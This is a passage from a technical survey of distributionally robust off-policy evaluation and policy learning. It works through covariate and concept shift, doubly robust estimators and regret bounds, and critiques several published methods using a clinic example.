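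The proof then splits the effect of estimating the propensities and regressions into three parts. The first contains only the regression error, and the second only the propensity error. Cross-fitting makes both averages of independent terms with mean zero, so they shrink at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. The third contains the product of the two errors and becomes the last term of the bound.

The printed proof has a gap because one inequality omits the effect of changing the policy while $\alpha$ stays the same. Including this effect changes the constants but not the rate.

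### How large the constants are

At the original clinic, with $\delta=0.1$ and five folds, the quantities in the bound are:

| Quantity | Value at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Entropy integral $\kappa$ of the four policies, at most | 1.18 |
| Smallest propensity $\eta$ | 0.2 |
| Smallest reward probability $b$ | 0.2 |
| Upper limit $\bar\alpha$ | 10 |
| Smallest best $\alpha$, for treating only group B | 1.01 |

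At 95% confidence, the first term is about 16 million divided by $\sqrt n$. Regret cannot exceed 1 in this example, so the bound is informative only with more than about 250 trillion records. The second term is $5{,}000\,r_\pi r_f$, which is below 1 only if the product of the two errors is below 0.0002, for example when both are about 0.014.

We can infer very little from these figures about how the learner would perform. The two best policies at the clinic have worst-case values of 0.44 and 0.38, and with 1,000 records the localised estimate for treating everyone has a standard error of about 0.024. A few thousand records should usually be enough to pick the right policy.

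Much of the bound's size comes from crude steps in the proof. For example, the number of grid points for $\alpha$ should enter only through the square root of a logarithm, but the proof replaces this with $\bar\alpha/\underline\alpha^2$. For the clinic, keeping the logarithm would reduce that term from 9.8 to less than 1.6 and the first part of the bound by a factor of about 2.5.

The bound's dependence on the radius $\delta$ is also misleading. As $\delta$ approaches zero, robust learning turns into ordinary learning, yet the factor $\bar\alpha=1/\delta$ makes the bound grow without limit. Si and colleagues' bound for known propensities doesn't depend on $\delta$. The theorem does establish the rate in $n$ and that the two nuisance errors multiply.

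### The learning experiment

Kallus and colleagues compared their learner with the SNIPS-based one on the simulated data from their evaluation experiment. The policies were small neural networks that output a probability for each action, and the weights came from a forest of 25 trees.

At a radius of $\delta=0.1$, the doubly robust learner consistently found better policies, but their worst-case values were only about 1% higher. The advantage shrank at radii of 0.2 and 0.3. Kallus and colleagues suggest this may be because the worst-case values of all policies approach the lowest possible reward as the radius grows, leaving less to gain. But the simulated rewards are normally distributed and have no lowest value, so this can't be the full explanation. The noisier predictions at small $\alpha$ probably contribute, as they did in the evaluation experiment.

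The small gain is less surprising because a learner only has to rank policies correctly, so an error that shifts every policy's estimated value by the same amount doesn't affect its choice. The simulation also has only two context variables, which makes it as easy a test of unknown propensities as the evaluation experiment.

The gain requires considerable computation. Each prediction is a weighted sum over the training records, so the running time grows with $n^2$, compared with $n$ for SNIPS. With 10,000 records, five actions and five folds, there are 50,000 predictions, each a sum over 8,000 records, which makes 400 million terms whenever $\alpha$ changes. The objective is also non-convex in the parameters of the neural network, so the experimenters repeated each policy update ten times from slightly different starting points and kept the best result on the training data.

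Some of this computation can be avoided when rewards take only a few values. Adding up the forest weights for each value once gives its predicted probability, such as the 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8 in the earlier example. Each later prediction in that example is then a sum of three terms, however many records there are.

Given the extra computation and the small gain, Kallus and colleagues still consider SNIPS with cross-fitted propensities attractive in many practical situations. They advise trying both learners and using the localised estimator to choose between the resulting policies.

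This comparison should use records that neither learner was trained on, because a policy tends to look better on the data it was learned from. Detecting a difference of 1% also takes a lot of data. At the clinic, 1% of a worst-case value of 0.38 is about 0.004. The analyst would need about 140,000 records to estimate a single policy's value with a standard error half that size. Comparing two policies that agree on most patients would take fewer, because the two estimates share much of their noise.

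### Prices and a test on hotel searches

Later work has extended the learner to actions that can take any value in a range, such as prices or doses. Leung, Huang and colleagues (2025) used weighting alone in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data*. For prices, Xu and colleagues combined weighting with the continuum of regressions.

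Both learners, like the pricing estimator described earlier, rely on records with nearby actions, so they learn more slowly. A learner that uses records within a distance $h$ of the policy's price has only about $nh$ of them to learn from, but a larger $h$ introduces more bias. Xu and colleagues prove that, with the best choice of $h$, regret falls at a rate of about $n^{-1/3}$ or $n^{-2/5}$, depending on how smoothly the purchase probability changes with the price. They show that the weighting-only learner can also achieve these rates, which improve on the $n^{-1/4}$ that Leung and colleagues proved. As with discrete actions, the regressions make the largest difference when the propensities are hard to estimate.

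In simulations, their learner found the policies with the highest worst-case values. They also tested it on real hotel searches from the travel site Expedia, with 45 context variables. They trained linear pricing policies on 500 searches for hotels with one to three stars, at a radius of 0.1, and designed the test around hotels with four or five stars. They scored each policy by resampling the test records to imitate a worst-case shift of radius 0.2 and taking the lowest estimated revenue over ten samples.

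| Learner | Lowest estimated revenue | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 6.201 | 0.683 |
| Robust, weighting only | 6.254 | 0.873 |
| Robust, doubly robust | 6.350 | 0.598 |

The differences are much smaller than the standard errors, so the test doesn't show that either robustness or double robustness helped. The revenue figures are also estimates from a linear model fitted to the training data, because nobody observed what customers would have done at the new prices. An error in that model could easily change the ranking.

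The computational problem also remains. Xu and colleagues use the same forest weights and alternating updates, and they call for more scalable optimisation, as Kallus and colleagues did in 2022. Mandal's method needs less computation because it calculates one doubly robust score per record and never updates it during the search. This works because only the contexts can shift in that version of the problem, so the worst environment can change the mix of patients but not how a given patient responds. The learner therefore needs only the mean effect of treatment in each context and no regressions for different values of $\alpha$.

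## Shift in the contexts alone

A KL ball around the joint distribution allows for worse responses as well as a different mix of patients. This makes the worst-case estimate needlessly pessimistic for the clinic's new branch, where only the mix differs. Methods for covariate shift keep the distribution of responses in each context fixed and let only the mix of contexts change.

### Reweighting to a known target

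Suppose the branch has registered its patients but has not treated anyone yet. The analyst then has $n_1$ contexts $Z_j$ from the target population as well as $n$ full records from the original clinic. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, extended the doubly robust estimator to this case. With $L(x)=P_1(x)/P_0(x)$ for the density ratio of the contexts, their estimate is

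$$\frac1{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_1}\sum_a\pi(a\mid Z_j)\,\hat\mu(Z_j,a)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat L(X_i)\,w_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big).$$

The estimator uses the reward model to predict outcomes for the branch's own patients, then uses the old records to correct the model's errors, with extra weight on the kinds of patient that are more common at the branch. The estimate converges to the right value if either the reward model or the combined weight $\hat L(X_i)w_i$ is right. Knowing the logging policy is enough for consistency in ordinary evaluation, but not here, because the analyst still has to estimate $L$. This is easy when there are only two groups of patients, but becomes hard when the contexts include dozens of variables.

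If the product of the two errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the variance is the lowest that any regular estimator can have:

$$\frac1n\,E_{P_0}\big[L(X)^2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X,A)\big]+\frac1{n_1}\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid Z)\,\mu(Z,a)\Big).$$

If the policy is to treat everyone at the branch, a treated B patient in the old records gets a weight of $2.5\times5=12.5$ and a treated A patient gets a weight of 1.25. The first expectation is 1.13, compared with 0.50 without the shift. Treated B patients make up 4% of the records but account for 88% of this expectation. With 1,000 old records and 1,000 registered patients, the standard error is 0.035, compared with 0.023 without the shift.

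Kato and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on public classification datasets, which they split unevenly to create a shift. On the Vehicle data, its mean squared error was between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on the logging policy, while the direct method's was between 0.04 and 0.21. On satellite images with uniformly random logging, however, its error was 0.154, compared with 0.022 for a weighting estimator.

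### When the records barely cover the target

A weight of 12.5 means that the log contains few of the cases that matter most. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) address this by changing the reward model. They train it in a game against an adversary that chooses the distribution of rewards for each context and action. The adversary's distribution must match the average squared reward in the logged data and the average product of the reward with each feature. The model minimises its prediction loss on the target cases, relative to a fixed base prediction.

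With a normal base prediction of mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the solution predicts

$$\hat\mu(x,a)=\frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2+b\,W(x,a)\,\ell(x,a)}{1/\sigma_0^2+b\,W(x,a)},\qquad W(x,a)=\frac{P_0(x)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)}{P_1(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)},$$

where the data determine the linear function $\ell$ and the constant $b$. $W$ is the reciprocal of the combined weight above. Where the log covers the target well, the prediction follows the data. Where $W$ is close to zero, it falls back on $\mu_0$.

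This is a cautious estimate of the policy value, not a worst-case value, and the fallback $\mu_0$ need not be pessimistic. A common choice is the average logged reward, which is 0.57 at the clinic. That would be a very optimistic guess for treated B patients, whose recovery rate is 0.2. For target cases that the log doesn't cover, the error bound of Guo and colleagues guarantees only as much accuracy as the base prediction $\mu_0$ has.

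The comparison covered 1,260 combinations of dataset, logging policy, target policy and context shift. Each reward model was used in a direct, a doubly robust and a self-normalised doubly robust estimator, and only the best of the three counted. The table shows how often each approach had the smallest error.

| Approach | Density ratios known | Density ratios estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | 40 | 60 |
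| Ordinary regression | 148 | 265 |
| Robust regression without density ratios | 93 | 84 |
| Robust regression, policy ratio only | 372 | 690 |
| Robust regression, policy and context ratios | 607 | 161 |

The two versions that use density ratios won in 78% of conditions when the ratios were known and 68% when they were estimated. The headline figure of over 72% is the average of these two rates. The robust approach won in over 90% of another 360 conditions, where only the policy changed.

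The last two rows matter most for covariate shift. Correcting for the change in contexts helped when the ratio was known. When the ratio had to be estimated, the version that ignored the change did better more than four times as often as the version that corrected for it. So even a sample of target contexts doesn't guarantee that reweighting will improve the estimate.

### A ball around the contexts

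Without any contexts from the target, the analyst can take the worst case over context distributions $Q$ close to the original one. Write $m_\pi(x)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\mu(x,a)$ for a policy's mean reward in context $x$. By the same duality as for the joint ball, the worst-case value is

$$\min_{D(Q\|P_{0,X})\le\delta}E_Q[m_\pi(X)]=\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{-\alpha\log E_{P_0}\big[e^{-m_\pi(X)/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

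The only difference is that the mean reward in each context replaces the individual reward. Random variation in reward that averages out over similar patients therefore no longer counts against a policy.

| Policy | Original clinic | Joint ball, $\delta=0.1$ | Context ball, $\delta=0.1$ | Context ball, $\delta=0.223$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only group A | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Treat everyone | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
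| Treat no one | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At $\delta=0.223$ the ball is just large enough to reach the branch, and the last column matches the values there. The context ball also changes the ranking of policies, which the joint ball cannot do when rewards are 0 or 1.

Restricting the shift to the contexts makes estimation harder, because the records contain individual rewards and not $m_\pi(x)$. Averaging $e^{-Y/\alpha}$ over the records, as the earlier estimators do, would give the worst case over the joint ball instead.

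### When robustness changes the best policy

Suppose the learner may choose any policy at all. Let $\pi^*$ take the action with the highest mean reward in every context. Then $m_{\pi^*}(x)\ge m_\pi(x)$ for every context $x$ and every policy $\pi$, so

$$E_Q[m_{\pi^*}(X)]\ge E_Q[m_\pi(X)]\quad\text{for every context distribution }Q.$$

The inequality still holds after taking the minimum over $Q$ on both sides, so $\pi^*$ has the highest worst-case value over any set of context distributions. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (Mo, Qi and Liu, 2020) notes this for two treatments. At most, robustness lets other policies tie with $\pi^*$. For example, once the ball is large enough to include a clinic with only B patients, treating only group A and treating no one both have a worst-case value of 0.50.

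The argument is about the best policy given unlimited data. A learner with few records of group B may still choose the wrong action for that group. But if it estimates the best action separately in each context, giving group B more weight doesn't help, because the weight adds no information about the group.

A restricted policy class changes the conclusion, because the learner then has to trade one group's interests against another's. If a rule forces the clinic to treat everyone or no one, treating no one becomes better once group B's share passes 40%. Moving from 20% to 40% has a KL divergence of

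$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.8}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.2}\approx0.105,$$

so the robust choice switches to treating no one at that radius. With a CVaR set, it switches when the analyst allows a group to become more than twice as common.

### Linear rules for two treatments

Mo and colleagues developed a method for restricted policy classes such as linear rules. Let $\theta(x)=\mu(x,1)-\mu(x,0)$ be the treatment effect in context $x$. They maximise the worst case of the advantage,

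$$\min_{Q}E_Q\big[(2\pi(X)-1)\,\theta(X)\big],$$

where $\pi(x)$ is 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. The advantage is twice the gain over choosing by coin toss. The minimum runs over density ratios $L(x)$ with $E_{P_0}[L(X)^k]\le c^k$, which is a Cressie-Read ball with $c=(1+k(k-1)\delta)^{1/k}$, or a CVaR set in the limit of large $k$.

The learner first estimates $\theta$ with a flexible method such as a causal forest, a random forest built to estimate treatment effects. It puts the estimate into the one-variable dual formula and replaces the abrupt change between treating and not treating with a smooth function. Then it alternates between updating the policy and updating the dual variables.

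In their main illustration, the treatment effect is $x_2+2x_1-x_1^3$ and the contexts are standard normal. The effect rises with $x_1$ near the center of the data but falls steeply farther out, a pattern no linear rule can capture. The target population is 2.4 standard deviations away, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.

| Linear rule | Advantage in training population | Advantage in target population |
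|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Robust, $k=2$, $c=20$ | 0.63 | 4.82 |
| Best linear rule for that population | 1.00 | 5.31 |

When the contexts don't shift, the robust rule loses more than a third of the advantage. Across all shifts of the mean up to this size, its relative regret ranged from 37 percentage points worse than the ordinary rule's to 85 points better.

A larger simulation used ten variables and 1,000 training records. Under the largest shift, the ordinary linear rule had an advantage of 1.57, compared with about 8.4 for the robust rules and 9.27 for the best linear rule. The robust learners used 50 target cases to choose the radius, so the simulation does not test a wholly unknown shift. A penalised linear regression with no protection against shift also improved on the ordinary rule, reaching 6.32, because it fits the treatment effect over the whole range of contexts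 instead of only finding the best boundary for the training population.

Covariate shift also requires the recorded context to include whatever is changing. If the clinic doesn't record a patient's group, patients with the same recorded context will seem to respond differently at the branch. Mo and colleagues simulated this with a hidden subgroup whose share fell from 75% to 10%. The ordinary rule had an advantage of 1.14 and the robust ones 1.16 and 1.27, while the best linear rule would have had 1.67. The better robust rule used outcomes from 50 randomised target patients to choose its radius, while the other used only their contexts.

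Their real-data test used an HIV drug trial in which only 368 of the 2,139 patients were women. They trained rules on 651 patients from two treatment arms and tested them only on women, measuring the rise in CD4 immune cell count after about 20 weeks.

| Rule | Mean rise in CD4 count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 | 0.86 |
| Robust, radius chosen from target contexts | 11.2 | 0.85 |
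| Robust, radius chosen from target outcomes | 11.8 | 0.84 |
| Robust, best radius in hindsight | 13.9 | 0.84 |

Only the last gain is large, and nobody could have picked that radius in advance. The standard errors understate the uncertainty about women in general, because they come from 1,500 random splits of the same 180 women, with 22 in each test set.

The theory is less relevant to these examples than it looks. The regret bound has one term that shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/3}$ and another proportional to the largest error in the estimated treatment effect, rather than to a product of two errors. More importantly, the bound measures regret against the best rule overall, which robustness doesn't change, and it applies to flexible policies that come ever closer to that rule.

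### Value and advantage are different under a shift

In a single environment, maximising the policy value is equivalent to maximising the advantage. The advantage equals $2E_Q[\pi(X)\theta(X)]-E_Q[\theta(X)]$, and the last term is the same for every policy. But that term varies with $Q$, so the two objectives can have different worst cases.

At the clinic, if a share $q$ of patients belongs to group B, the advantage of treating everyone is $0.2-0.5q$, which is lowest when group B is most common. The advantage of treating no one is $0.5q-0.2$, which is lowest when group B is rarest. Treating no one is therefore penalised in the worst case for the benefit that group A patients miss, although its recovery rate is 0.50 with any mix of patients. The robust choice then switches to treating no one at a radius of about 0.83 instead of 0.105. At the radius that just includes the branch, the worst-case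 advantage is −0.05 for treating everyone and −0.20 for treating no one, so the learner would treat everyone and get a recovery rate of 0.45 at the branch instead of 0.50.

Mandal also maximises the advantage, but notes that the analysis extends to $E_Q[\pi(X)\theta(X)]$, the gain over treating no one. At the clinic, this objective switches at 0.105, as the policy value does. The gain and the policy value can still differ when untreated patients do better in some contexts than in others.

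### Doubly robust scores inside the ball

The method of Mo and colleagues depends heavily on the estimated treatment effect. Mandal tries to reduce this dependence with a doubly robust score for each record,

$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat\mu(X_i,1)-\hat\mu(X_i,0)+\frac{A_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1-\hat e(X_i))}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big),$$

where $\hat e(x)$ is the estimated probability of treatment. The algorithm uses one third of the data to fit $\hat\mu$, another to fit $\hat e$, and the last to choose the policy:

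$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{q}\ \sum_i q_i\,(2\pi(X_i)-1)\,\hat\Gamma_i.$$

The weights $q_i$ sum to 1 and stay within a KL, chi-squared (Cressie-Read with $k=2$) or CVaR set around equal weights. Both models must be accurate for every mix of contexts in the set, so the algorithm trains them robustly too.

For policies with $d$ parameters, the stated regret bound is of order $n^{-(\beta+\gamma)}+\sqrt{d\log n/n}$, where the outcome and propensity errors shrink as $n^{-\beta}$ and $n^{-\gamma}$. The $n^{-1/2}$ rate, up to the logarithmic factor, therefore requires $\beta+\gamma\ge1/2$, although the abstract claims it more broadly. The theorem also assumes that treatment probabilities change smoothly with the policy's parameters. This excludes decision trees, because moving a threshold abruptly switches some patients from one treatment to the other.

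A more serious problem is that the scores include random variation in individual patients' outcomes. At the clinic, even with perfect models, a treated patient in group A who doesn't recover has a score of −1.2, although the treatment effect in that group is 0.2. The minimum over $q$ can shift weight to such patients specifically, which no change in the mix of contexts could do.

Suppose the clinic also records each patient's exact height, which has no effect on recovery but makes every context unique. With $\delta=0.1$ in a KL ball, the true worst-case advantage of treating everyone is 0.00, but the algorithm's estimate converges to −0.34 even with perfect models and unlimited data. The error in the proof is a step that equates a worst case over contexts with a worst case that can also change which treatments patients received. The regret bound therefore doesn't follow for this algorithm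 unless the scores have no noise within a context.

Mandal's version for known groups avoids the problem. It averages the scores within each group before taking the worst case over the groups' shares, so chance variation in individual scores averages out. For $k$ groups, the statistical part of the regret scales as $\sqrt{k\log k/n}$. The part due to the fitted models depends on the number of records in each group and usually comes mostly from small groups, so it helps to collect more data on those groups or model them better. For a clinic with two recorded groups, this version matches the shift exactly.

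### Faster rates under a margin condition

Even with known treatment effects, the estimated worst case tends to be too high. It is the maximum of a sample average over dual variables, and maximizing favors values of those variables for which sampling noise raises the average. Mandal bounds this bias by a constant times $n^{-1/2}$, which is large enough to hide any faster convergence.

The remedy is to split the sample again, estimating the best dual variables for each policy on one part and then using those fixed values to evaluate the policy on another. Fixing the dual variables can bias the estimate downward but not upward. Near the maximum, this bias is proportional to the square of the error in the dual variables, so it is of order $1/n$ up to a logarithmic factor.

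The faster rate also needs a margin condition, meaning that few patients have a treatment effect close to zero. For some $s>0$ and $t_0>0$,

$$P_0\big(|\theta(X)|\le t\big)\le(t/t_0)^s\quad\text{for }0\le t\le t_0.$$

A large $s$ means that almost everyone clearly benefits or clearly suffers. For a given $s$, the stated regret is of order $n^{-(1+s)/(2+s)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the errors of the fitted models. This is $n^{-2/3}$ for $s=1$ and approaches $n^{-1}$ as $s$ grows. Mandal derives this for KL balls of any radius and for chi-squared balls of small radius. The proofs use the same noisy scores as the first algorithm, so they have the same gap.

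The second part of the margin assumption requires the policy class to contain $\pi^*$, the best rule in every context. That rule is optimal at every radius, including zero, so the robust and ordinary learners have the same target policy. This removes most of the reason for robustness.

An ordinary learner that finds it quickly also has a small worst-case-value regret. Let $Q_\pi$ be the worst context distribution for a policy $\pi$, with density ratio $L_\pi$. The worst-case value of $\pi^*$ is at most its value under $Q_\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is at least as good as $\pi$ in every context. The worst-case-value regret of $\pi$ is therefore at most

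$$E_{Q_\pi}\big[m_{\pi^*}(X)-m_\pi(X)\big]\le\max_xL_\pi(x)\,\big(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\big).$$

The same argument works for the advantage. As Mandal notes, Kitagawa and Tetenov had already proved the rate $n^{-(1+s)/(2+s)}$ for ordinary learning under this condition. That rate also holds in the worst case whenever the density ratio is bounded, and in a CVaR set the ratio is at most $1/\tau$. So a fast rate is possible for CVaR, at least when the propensities are known, which answers a question that Mandal leaves open. The harder question is whether fast rates are possible when the class excludes $\pi^*$ and the robust and ordinary choices differ.

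### The welfare-to-work simulation

Mandal tested the first algorithm on simulated data modeled on a Californian job-training program for welfare recipients. The algorithm learned decision trees of depth 2 from the records of 400 people in each of three counties, and Mandal tested them on 1,500 people in each of three other counties. The contexts were age, education, earlier earnings, sex and marital status, and the reward was 1 for finding work.

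The counties differ in their populations, but the simulation also reverses the effect of education. In Riverside, the county used for training data, job training raises the chance of employment by about 36 percentage points for a person of average age with two more years of education than the county mean. In Alameda, the test county, it lowers the chance for such a person by 17 points.

Reweighting the training population cannot produce this reversal. A person with 14 years of education benefits in all three training counties, but a similar person is harmed in Alameda. This is a concept shift, which lies outside a context ball of any radius, so the theory does not protect against it.

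The CVaR learner nevertheless did clearly better than the ordinary one in two of the test counties, Alameda and Butte. The CVaR and KL learners also both beat the ordinary one in the training counties, where protection against a shift should bring no benefit. This suggests that much of the gain came from less overfitting or from differences in how the learners searched for trees. The robust trees may also have relied less on education, which would have helped in the test counties. The result is encouraging for the algorithm in practice, but it is only weak evidence of robustness to a changed mix of contexts.

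## Shift in the outcomes alone

In the earlier clinic example of concept shift, the patient mix stayed at 80 to 20 while the illness became resistant to the drug. A ball around the contexts excludes that environment at every radius. A joint ball can include it, but also includes changes in the patient mix that the analyst may be able to rule out.

### The case for guarding only against changed outcomes

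Wang and colleagues argue that an analyst can often observe the target contexts and reweight the old records to match, but can't correct for a change in outcomes before the policy runs there. They therefore take the worst case only over the outcomes. A joint ball also allows the contexts to change, which makes the estimate lower than it needs to be.

This argument fails when no target contexts exist yet, for example when a firm is about to enter a market. Even with target contexts, if the analyst has to estimate the density ratio, correcting for the change can make estimates worse, as it often did in the tests by Guo and colleagues. Reweighting also fails if the target population includes kinds of people who never appear in the records.

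### A separate worst case in each context

Wang and colleagues keep the distribution of contexts fixed and let the outcome distribution in each context move by a KL divergence of at most $\delta$. The value is the average of the resulting worst cases:

$$V^{\mathrm c}_\delta(\pi)=E_{P_0}\Big[\min_{Q:\,D(Q\,\|\,P_{0,Y\mid X})\le\delta}E_Q\big[Y(\pi(X))\mid X\big]\Big].$$

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the joint divergence is the divergence of the contexts plus the average divergence of the outcomes given context. In the concept-shift set, the first term is zero and the second is at most $\delta$, because the outcome divergence is at most $\delta$ in each context. Every environment in the set therefore belongs to the joint ball of radius $\delta$, so the worst-case value under concept shift can't be lower than the worst-case value over the joint ball.

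| Policy | Original clinic | Joint ball, $\delta=0.1$ | Concept shift only, $\delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only group A | 0.66 | 0.441 | 0.444 |
| Treat everyone | 0.60 | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| Treat no one | 0.50 | 0.280 | 0.280 |

The two values differ most when everyone is treated, because the groups' recovery rates are furthest apart under treatment. When no one is treated, both groups recover at the same rate, so a change in the mix of groups has no effect.

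The joint ball is larger because it lets the mix change and because it limits only the average divergence, so one group's outcomes can change a lot if the other group's change little. If we fix the mix but keep the limit on the average, the value of treating everyone is 0.395. Most of the difference between 0.378 and 0.398 therefore comes from the mix.

However, comparing the two sets at the same radius favors the smaller one. The resistant illness changes outcomes only in group A, where the divergence is 0.192. To include this shift, a joint ball needs a radius of $0.8\times0.192\approx0.154$, while the concept-shift set needs 0.192. At these radii, treating everyone has a worst-case value of 0.325 over the joint ball and 0.321 over the concept-shift set. Knowing that the mix is fixed does not improve the worst-case value here, because the concept-shift set has to allow an equally large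 change in group B.

The concept-shift value can also rank policies differently from the ordinary value, even when rewards are 0 or 1. At $\delta=0.1$, a recovery rate of 0.5 can fall by 0.22, but a rate of 0.2 can fall by only 0.15. If group B made up 45% of the clinic's patients, treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.475, compared with 0.500 for treating no one, but their concept-shift values would be 0.288 and 0.280. The robust choice would be to treat everyone, because the recovery rate of patients who rarely recover under treatment can't fall as far.

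This reversal needs a restricted policy class. If the learner can choose freely in every context, it picks the action with the best worst case there, which for 0/1 rewards is the action with the highest success rate. With other rewards, robustness can change the choice in a single context. For normally distributed rewards the worst case of an action is exactly

$$\mu(x,a)-\sigma_a\sqrt{2\delta},$$

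so a less variable action can beat one with a higher mean.

### Dual variables that depend on the context

In a single context $x$, the duality behind the joint ball works as before, with conditional expectations:

$$\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{-\alpha\log E\big[e^{-Y(\pi(x))/\alpha}\mid X=x\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

But now each context has its own best $\alpha$. If the policy treats everyone and $\delta=0.1$, the best $\alpha$ is 1.10 in group A and 0.61 in group B. With two groups, the analyst can solve the problem separately in each. When contexts contain continuous variables, few records share a context, so the analyst has to estimate $\alpha$ as a function of $x$.

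Wang and colleagues do this by keeping a second dual variable, $\nu$, the multiplier for the condition that the density ratio has mean 1. They define the loss

$$\ell(y;\alpha,\nu)=\alpha\exp\Big(-\frac{y+\nu}{\alpha}-1\Big)+\nu+\alpha\delta$$

and show that the worst case in context $x$ is minus the smallest achievable mean loss there. Setting the derivative with respect to $\nu$ to zero gives $\nu=\alpha\big(\log E[e^{-Y/\alpha}\mid X=x]-1\big)$, and substituting this returns the formula with the logarithm.

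The version with $\nu$ is easier to estimate because it contains only a mean. The analyst can choose flexible functions $\alpha(x)$ and $\nu(x)$, such as splines, and minimise the total loss over the records in which the logged action matches the policy:

$$\min_{\alpha(\cdot),\,\nu(\cdot)}\ \sum_{i:\,A_i=\pi(X_i)}\ell\big(Y_i;\alpha(X_i),\nu(X_i)\big).$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation, and ordinary regression is another example. The minimisation here needs no propensity weights because, under unconfoundedness, the matching records in each context have the right outcome distribution. The propensities affect how many matching records there are, but not which $\alpha$ and $\nu$ are best in that context.

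Mistakes in the dual functions $\alpha$ and $\nu$ can only lower the target, because any choice of the two gives a lower bound on the worst case. Small mistakes have only a second-order effect, because the loss is flat near its minimum. For example, using group A's $\alpha$ in both groups, with the matching $\nu$ in each, lowers the value of treating everyone by 0.003.

### The estimator

The remaining task is to estimate the mean loss under the policy. Wang and colleagues use the doubly robust correction, with the loss in place of the reward:

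1. Split the records into at least three folds, and set one aside for evaluation.
2. Use a second fold to fit the propensities $\hat\pi_0$ and the dual functions $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\nu$.
3. Use a third fold to fit a regression $\hat g(x)$ that predicts the loss $\hat\ell_i=\ell(Y_i;\hat\alpha(X_i),\hat\nu(X_i))$ from the context, among records that match the policy.
4. On the fold set aside, average $\hat g(X_i)+w_i\big(\hat\ell_i-\hat g(X_i)\big)$, where $w_i$ is $1/\hat\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)$ for matching records and zero for the others.
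5. Rotate the folds, average the results and reverse the sign.

The third fold is necessary because the regression predicts a quantity that depends on the fitted dual functions. If both were fitted on the same records, the dual functions could adapt to the noise that the regression predicts. The drawback is that each model is fitted on less data, at most 2,500 of 7,500 records with three folds.

The estimate is asymptotically normal around the true value, at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate, if the fitted models meet two conditions. The product of the propensity and regression errors must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, as in other doubly robust methods. The dual functions must also converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and accuracy in the other models can't compensate for slower convergence, even if the propensities are known exactly.

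That is harder than estimating the single $\alpha$ of the joint ball. If the dual functions have $p$ derivatives and the context has $d$ continuous variables, Wang and colleagues cite an error of about $n^{-p/(2p+d)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only when $p>d/2$, so five variables require more than 2.5 derivatives and 45 require more than 22.5.

The theory also requires the probability of the lowest reward to be below $e^{-\delta}$ for every action in every context, so the radius must be small if that reward is common in even one context. At the clinic, 80% of treated B patients don't recover, so the radius must stay below 0.223. When the policy is to treat everyone, the joint ball allows any radius up to 0.92, because only 40% of all patients don't recover.

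Within these limits, the estimate is precise enough at the clinic. For the policy of treating everyone, with $\delta=0.1$, the variance times $n$ is 0.51, slightly below the 0.56 of the localised estimator for the joint ball. So with 1,000 records, the standard error is about 0.023.

### Learning is simpler than with a joint ball

A learner for the joint ball needs regressions for a continuum of $\alpha$ values, since each policy has its own best $\alpha$. Under concept shift alone, the worst case in one context doesn't depend on what happens in others, so a policy's best dual variables in context $x$ depend only on the action it takes there.

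It is enough to fit one pair of dual functions and one loss regression for each action in each fold. With three actions and three folds, this means nine pairs of dual functions, nine regressions and three propensity models, however many policies are in the class. The learner then calculates a score for every record and action:

$$\hat\Gamma_i(a)=-\hat g_a(X_i)-\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=a\}}{\hat\pi_0(a\mid X_i)}\big(\hat\ell_{i,a}-\hat g_a(X_i)\big),$$

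where $\hat\ell_{i,a}$ is the loss under action $a$'s dual functions. The learned policy maximises the average of $\hat\Gamma_i(\pi(X_i))$. The scores stay fixed during the search, so existing software for ordinary policy learning, including exact search over shallow trees, works without changes.

The same approach also works when the contexts change in a way the analyst can measure. The analyst averages the regression predictions over contexts from the target and gives the correction term an extra weight equal to the estimated density ratio. At the clinic's branch, where half the patients are in group B, the concept-shift values at $\delta=0.1$ are 0.266 for treating everyone and 0.280 for treating no one. Correcting for the mix of patients reverses the ranking, and the worst case still protects against changed responses. Wang and colleagues prove similar guarantees for this version if the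 density ratio is bounded.

### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Let $\underline\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$ be the smallest and largest best $\alpha$ over all contexts and actions, $\bar\nu$ the largest absolute value of the best $\nu$, and $\eta$ the smallest propensity. For large enough samples, Wang and colleagues prove that the regret in concept-shift value is, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, at most

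$$\frac{6}{\eta\sqrt n}\Big(\bar\alpha\,e^{\bar\nu/\underline\alpha-1}+\bar\nu+\bar\alpha\delta\Big)\Big(65+8\kappa+\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is again the entropy integral of the policy class. The clinic's numbers at $\delta=0.1$ and 95% confidence give about $19{,}000/\sqrt n$, which is below 1 only with more than 370 million records. As with the earlier bounds, the useful information is the rate. "Large enough" also depends on how quickly the fitted models converge, which the theorem doesn't specify.

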